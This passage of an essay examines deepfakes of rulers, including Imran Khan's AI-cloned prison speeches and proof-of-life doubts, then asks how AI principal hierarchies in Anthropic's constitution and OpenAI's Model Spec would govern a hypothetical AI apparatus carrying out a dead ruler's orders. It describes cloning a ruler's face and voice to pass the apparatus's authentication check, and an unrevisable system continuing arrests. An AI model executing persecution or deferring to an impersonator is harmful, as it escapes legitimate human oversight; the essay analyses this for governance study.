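The video was probably genuine, but it failed to reassure people. The possibility of a deepfake made the rumours worse, though the soldiers' stated complaint did not depend on the video being fake. A real recording of a very sick ruler is evidence that he may be unable to govern, so the people around him have a reason to prefer a fake that shows him looking well.

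### Imran Khan's voice from prison

Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, went to prison in August 2023. In December his party played a speech of about four minutes in an AI clone of his voice at an online rally. Khan had sent notes through his lawyers, the party turned them into a script in his style, and ElevenLabs software read it aloud. The party told listeners that AI had produced the voice. It released another such speech after the February 2024 election, this time claiming victory.

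The speeches let Khan communicate when his jailers were trying to prevent it, and because he was alive, he could have disowned them through his lawyers. But listeners could not tell which words were his and which the party had added, so they had to trust the party. If Khan had died and the party had kept his death secret, it could have continued making speeches in the same way. Opponents could use the same technology, and shortly before the election, fake recordings circulated in which Khan's side seemed to call for a boycott.

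In November 2025 rumours spread that Khan had died in prison. The authorities had not let his relatives see him for weeks, and one of his sons publicly complained that there was no proof he was alive. On 2 December the authorities let one of Khan's sisters visit, and she reported that he was physically well. A recording could hardly have proved that he was alive, because millions of people had already heard a convincing copy of his voice.

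### Concealment and proof of life

Deepfakes could make it easier to hide a ruler's death from people who are not suspicious. A provincial governor who gets a routine call in the ruler's voice may have no reason to doubt it. The Taliban hid Mullah Omar's death for two years with written statements in his name, and an occasional fake voice message might have satisfied some of the commanders who demanded proof that he was alive.

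Once people suspect that a ruler is dead or incapacitated, fakes seem more likely to deepen the suspicion than to calm it. Bongo's video did not end the rumours about him, and the AI videos of Mojtaba Khamenei added to the speculation in Iran. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars get when the existence of deepfakes lets them dismiss real evidence as fake. A rival could benefit this way by insisting that a living ruler's genuine message was forged. The ruler would then have to appear in person, which might be dangerous or beyond his strength.

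These cases cannot show which effect is larger, because a fake that fooled everyone would not be known as a fake. They suggest that a recording is now weak evidence that a ruler is alive and capable, and that a visit from someone independent is much stronger evidence.

Imitation also affects who can revise a ruler's orders. The hypothetical apparatus accepts changes only after a face and voice check. With enough recordings, the chief of staff might be able to clone the ruler's face and voice well enough to pass. The apparatus would then take orders from a living person again. Making the check harder to fake would also make it more likely that nobody could change the orders after the ruler had a stroke.

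### Whose instructions a model should follow

AI companies publish rules on whose instructions their models should follow. In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith describe three kinds of principal, which Claude should generally trust in this order: Anthropic, operators (usually businesses that build products with Claude), and users. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on who they are. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a similar chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's.

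Authority that comes from a role does not end when the person in that role dies. Instructions that the ruler wrote as the apparatus's operator would have the same standing after his stroke. But a chief of staff who logged in to the same account would take over the ruler's role and could change the instructions. An apparatus that followed these rules would therefore be fairly easy for the living to take over.

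An AI that follows its developer's rules should also refuse most of the ruler's orders from the start. OpenAI's basic principles rule out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance. Askell and Carlsmith note that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and they want Claude to refuse as one of those people might. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether it was gained by a fair process, whether it is used openly, and whether it remains subject to checks and can later be undone. A system designed so that nobody can revise it fails the last test. Claude's constitution also absolutely forbids it to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its armed forces or its economy.

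Askell and Carlsmith also cover the case in which Claude's proper chain of principals is compromised, for example because someone has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or is training it without authorisation. If Claude has strong evidence of this, it should withdraw its help and become safely passive. It should do the same if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining.

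If a ruler stole Claude, a model that followed its constitution would refuse to run his police, but it would not resist if his engineers retrained it to do so. This is an awkward consequence of the constitution's approach, which is close to Harms's later view that an agent whose principal has died should stop acting but keep listening.

Neither company has a specific rule for a principal who dies or loses capacity. A ruler's death would not count as a compromise of Claude's chain of principals, because Anthropic would still be there. Under the most relevant rules, which concern long tasks, Claude may bring a process to an orderly close or seek someone's attention if it notices that no human is aware the process is still running. In the invented country, though, the police read the apparatus's reports every day, so Claude could reasonably conclude that humans were aware of the process, even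 if none of them could change its orders. Claude's duty not to resist shutdown would help the dockers only if someone with the authority and means to shut it down were willing to do so.

OpenAI's rules are stricter about time. A model that works by itself for long periods should agree with its user or developer on what it may do. The agreement must include a time limit, and the model stops when the limit expires unless someone renews the agreement. Like the seven-day limit on Anthropic's recurring tasks, this limit would end the arrests of dockers unless someone renewed the agreement from the ruler's account.

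### States that write their own rules

These rules apply only to models whose developers adopt them, and developers do not always succeed in making models follow them. Anthropic's constitution does not fully apply to some of the company's specialised models.

A government that uses a model on a foreign company's servers also depends on that company. People in California could disable the apparatus by cutting off access, just as a technician could by cutting the electricity. A ruler could avoid this dependence by running a model on his own machines. OpenAI stated in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not want control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few", but a state with its own model can ignore that view.

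China already has AI that could help carry out a ruler's standing orders. Shanghai's prosecutors added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to their system in March 2025. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so others can run and modify them without its help. In 2023, China's education ministry set up a national laboratory that develops language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion in those languages.

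The Chinese state also writes rules for the models that companies offer to the public. Under a 2025 national standard that Ryan and colleagues describe, developers must exclude any training data source with more than 5% "illegal or undesirable" material. They must also test each model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Regulations require the models to respect "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to subvert state power.

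Such rules require a model to follow the party's current doctrine rather than one man's wishes, and party officials can rewrite them after any leader dies. A ruler who wanted a model to obey him personally, even after his death, would have to set different rules for it. Foreign developers' codes of conduct would not prevent him from trying if he had capable engineers and his own model.
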